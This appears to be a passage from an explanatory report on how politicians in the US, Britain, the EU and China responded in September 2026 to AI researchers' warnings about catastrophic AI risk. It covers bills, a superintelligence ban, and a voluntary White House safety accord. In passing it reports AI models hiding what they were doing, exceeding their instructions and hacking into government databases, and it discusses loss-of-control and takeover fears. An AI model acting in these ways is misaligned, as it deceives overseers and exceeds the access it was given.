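The computer magazine PC Format distinguished between Trump's two accusations, reporting that he called fears about AI a "mistyfikacja" and calls for restrictions a "chory spisek". It therefore avoided Reuters' mistake about the first. It also linked to the morning post on Truth Social, where readers could check his words. The magazine was openly critical of him, remarking that somebody clearly had too much free time, and cited NBC News on how far his views were from those of most Americans.

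No Polish politician is known to have responded to Chughtai, Engels or the hoax posts. PCh24.pl quotes no politicians except Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, who compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse.

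## Did other politicians and governments respond?

The reports on the political reaction don't quote any politician replying to Bilal Chughtai or Josh Engels by name. When politicians discussed a particular researcher that month, it was usually Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a week before Chughtai's post. Others responded to the warnings in general or to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

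A bill to ban superintelligence and an agreement between the White House and six technology companies followed the two men's posts later in September, but both grew out of plans that politicians had announced before Chughtai spoke.

### Congress

Members of Congress were calling for new rules before either man posted. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), published on 10 September, describes their statements as a response to Coxon. It reports that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and that Democrats led it, joined by a smaller number of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, also a Republican, pointed to a bill on "catastrophic risks" that he was writing with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had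 been working on the bill "for quite a while", so Coxon did not prompt it, though he may have made it more urgent.

The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued against a new law on Sunday 13 September, the day after Engels's post and the day before Chughtai's. He told CNN and NBC that AI needed some guardrails but that the companies should take the lead on safety, according to Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026). He also said Americans shouldn't panic. He argued that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", as quoted in NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development down. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay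 the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

On Tuesday 15 September, Johnson said that the industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him on the companies: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Of all the statements by leading politicians, this comes closest to answering Chughtai, who had posted the previous afternoon. But Johnson had already made similar comments on Sunday, so he may not have been responding to the post.

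Johnson's complaint that the companies "all have very different ideas" about guardrails weakens his own argument, because it makes them less likely to agree on any by themselves. Chughtai had described a "manic race" between them, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Johnson's better point was that Congress knows less about the technology than the people building it, so a hurried law could be a bad one. That is a reason to write the law carefully, or to wait if the danger is as small as he thought.

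Stan reported in The Next Web that Johnson and the vice-president, JD Vance, had backed Trump after the hoax posts. Johnson opposed a moratorium, but none of these reports quotes him calling the danger a hoax. He also wanted guardrails, whereas Trump had written that a strong president was enough. Vance reportedly compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse, which questions their motives but leaves open whether AI is dangerous. In an opinion piece for Salon, *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) called Vance's position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

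Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, openly disagreed with the word "hoax". He was about to retire, so he risked less than his colleagues by contradicting the president. Even so, he wanted the industry to draft the first rules and Congress to turn some of them into law.

### Sanders and Bannon

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both spoke in favour of limits on AI on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, a conference organised by an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had announced their appearance, alongside Coxon, about ten hours before Chughtai posted, so it was not arranged in response to him. Readers of Politis might think otherwise, because its article on Chughtai mentioned both men.

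Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, called Trump's ignorance of AI embarrassing, and urged him to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon spoke after him and also attacked the technology industry's power. But he wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026).

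Sanders and Bannon disagreed over China, which matters for what Chughtai and Engels wanted. Sanders hoped the United States and China would agree to slow down together, while Bannon hoped to hold China back. Holding China back might give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely, but it would also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*.

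### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill came nine days after Chughtai's post but was not a response to him, since Axios had reported on the planned ban on 3 September, four days before Coxon resigned.

The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists the main terms. The bill would

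- ban everyone from developing or deploying superintelligence,
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models,
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution,
- and commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

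Despite its name, the ban would cover AGI as well as superintelligence, because the sponsors' definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which is close to the outcome Chughtai had warned about.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would prohibit systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The provision on self-modification bears directly on recursive self-improvement, Engels's main worry. The provision on deception could cover models already in use, since Engels had cited recent incidents in which models hid what they were doing, but much would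 depend on how the new agency interpreted "deceive".

Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, also supported the bill. Speaking only for himself, he called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. The Associated Press quotes him in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), which mentions neither Chughtai nor Engels. Scholz made a stronger claim than Chughtai while still working at the company, but it got far less attention than Chughtai's post.

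Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and it has not become law. Even some people who worry about superintelligence wanted something milder. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

The main objection to the pause is that China might not join it. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is good evidence that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, but it is less helpful on how to verify compliance, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a company is training in a data centre. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

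### Narrower bills

Congress also had several less sweeping proposals to choose from. Roll Call describes these:

| Sponsors | Main terms | Position in September |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; no state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced in the House |
| Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for risks, including loss of control | Not enough support for a vote |
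| Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | A "kill switch" in powerful models; new federal power to order shutdowns | Not enough support for a vote |
| John Thune (Republican), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), with Ted Cruz (Republican) | Rules on catastrophic risk | Text not yet public |
| Mark Warner and Brian Schatz (Democrats) | A federal safety board sees new models at least 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |

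The bill by Hawley and Blumenthal comes closest to addressing Chughtai's concern about losing control of AI, but testing a model for that danger does not slow its development. The sponsors of the five proposals disagreed about who should do the testing and whether a federal law should override state laws. Four of the proposals had sponsors from both parties, so Republican opposition to regulation was not the only obstacle.

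Some states moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order on 18 September to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan four days later. Cappelletti describes both as possible presidential candidates who wanted to show they were taking AI seriously, so electoral ambition could explain their timing at least as well as any one warning.

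### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Google DeepMind is based in London, so the British government had more reason than most to comment on the departures. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to a warning from the researcher Coxon rather than to the departures. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, reports that Fortune asked Narayan about Coxon's claim at the Labour Party conference in late September.

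Narayan said that when people inside the labs are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". He thought testing models was useful but "clearly insufficient", and that countries needed to strengthen their defences. But he was more concerned about cyberattacks and the spread of tools that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. He was also concerned about models exceeding their instructions, though he thought it took several large logical steps to get from there to a threat to human existence. Chughtai had tried to supply some of those steps by connecting the Hugging Face incident to a future misaligned superintelligence. Narayan's answer is therefore closer to disagreeing with Chughtai's conclusion than to endorsing it.

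The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told the United Nations General Assembly the week before that frontier labs were a "multiplier of risk". He offered Britain as an impartial mediator between countries with competing interests. Narayan hoped to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to get countries to agree on principles, but the White House had reportedly told G20 members not to pursue new global rules.

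Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also commented on Coxon's resignation. The broadcaster BNN Bloomberg carried his remarks on its website with Reuters' 10 September story, so they came before the two Google DeepMind researchers posted.

Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reported on 15 September that Europe and China were both calling for guardrails while Trump dismissed fears of extinction. The article came out only hours after the first reports on Chughtai, but the European Union's position was much older. At the start of September, before any of that month's resignations or public warnings, EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen defended European regulation to Axios during a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where the Trump administration was urging countries to avoid Europe's approach. Virkkunen thought that Europe and the United States often ended up addressing the same safety concerns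 anyway, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), published on 4 September.

Reports on the political reaction mostly cover Washington, London, Brussels and Beijing. They give no position for the governments of France, India, Greece, Israel or Ukraine, though those governments may still have responded. Newspapers in several of these countries covered Chughtai or Engels as technology news, and an official's remark at home could easily have gone unreported abroad.

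### China

During his state visit to Washington in late September, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse and abuse, according to the Chinese account of the talks reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

Misuse means people using AI to do harm, while Chughtai and Engels were mainly worried about systems that act against people's intentions. The phrase in Stan's headline, "always under human control", is closer to their concern. Neither phrase commits China to slower development.

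Xi's offer weakens one of Trump's arguments against a slowdown. Trump wrote on 14 September that Xi had ruled out any Chinese limits on AI. Ten days later, by China's account, Xi proposed cooperating on at least some dangers. A government's summary of its own diplomacy is poor evidence of what it would accept, but the United States could have tested the offer by proposing specific limits.

Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though the summit had made some progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi still disagreed in November, when Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*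 (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had announced at the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake, so the accord is about today's advanced AI. The bill by Sanders and Casar uses the same word for systems that nobody has built.

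The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits and calls the agreement "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules, which means no court can enforce it.

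The White House released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that day, signed by Trump and the executives. It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and sets out specific steps, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The accord's independent audits come closest to what Engels had asked for, since he wanted more outside organisations to hold AI companies to account. But if the companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to go easy on them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the reports on the accord mentions a promise to slow down, which both men had wanted.

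### Whether Trump changed his position

The accord appears to reverse Trump's position in the hoax posts. He had written that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed, but he then signed a document calling for several others. The text also includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" at some point, Roll Call reports.

But Trump's opposition to new rules had hardly changed. On the day of the signing he mostly repeated his earlier views, and when reporters asked why the companies should regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Cruz blocked Warner's bill in the Senate the same day. The accord was partly a return to what Trump had said on 13 September, when he told reporters that "we can put guardrails". The next day he wrote that he was the only guardrail necessary.

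Signing also did not require him to accept that AI might kill everyone. Controls and audits help against cyberattacks and leaks of dangerous information too, so he could support them for those reasons and still call an AI takeover a hoax without contradicting himself.

Senator Schatz objected to relying on voluntary promises because some of the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that they would put safety ahead of their share price. Trump's confidence in the people who run them doesn't answer this objection, because even a well-meaning chief executive has to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

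The departures from Google DeepMind probably had little to do with the accord. On 13 September, a day before Chughtai posted, Johnson had proposed a meeting between Trump and the heads of the AI companies. Engels and Amodei had both posted by then, but CNN asked Johnson about Amodei's essay. Roll Call cites news of AI models hacking into government databases and growing public scepticism of the technology as the background to the White House meeting, not the resignations.
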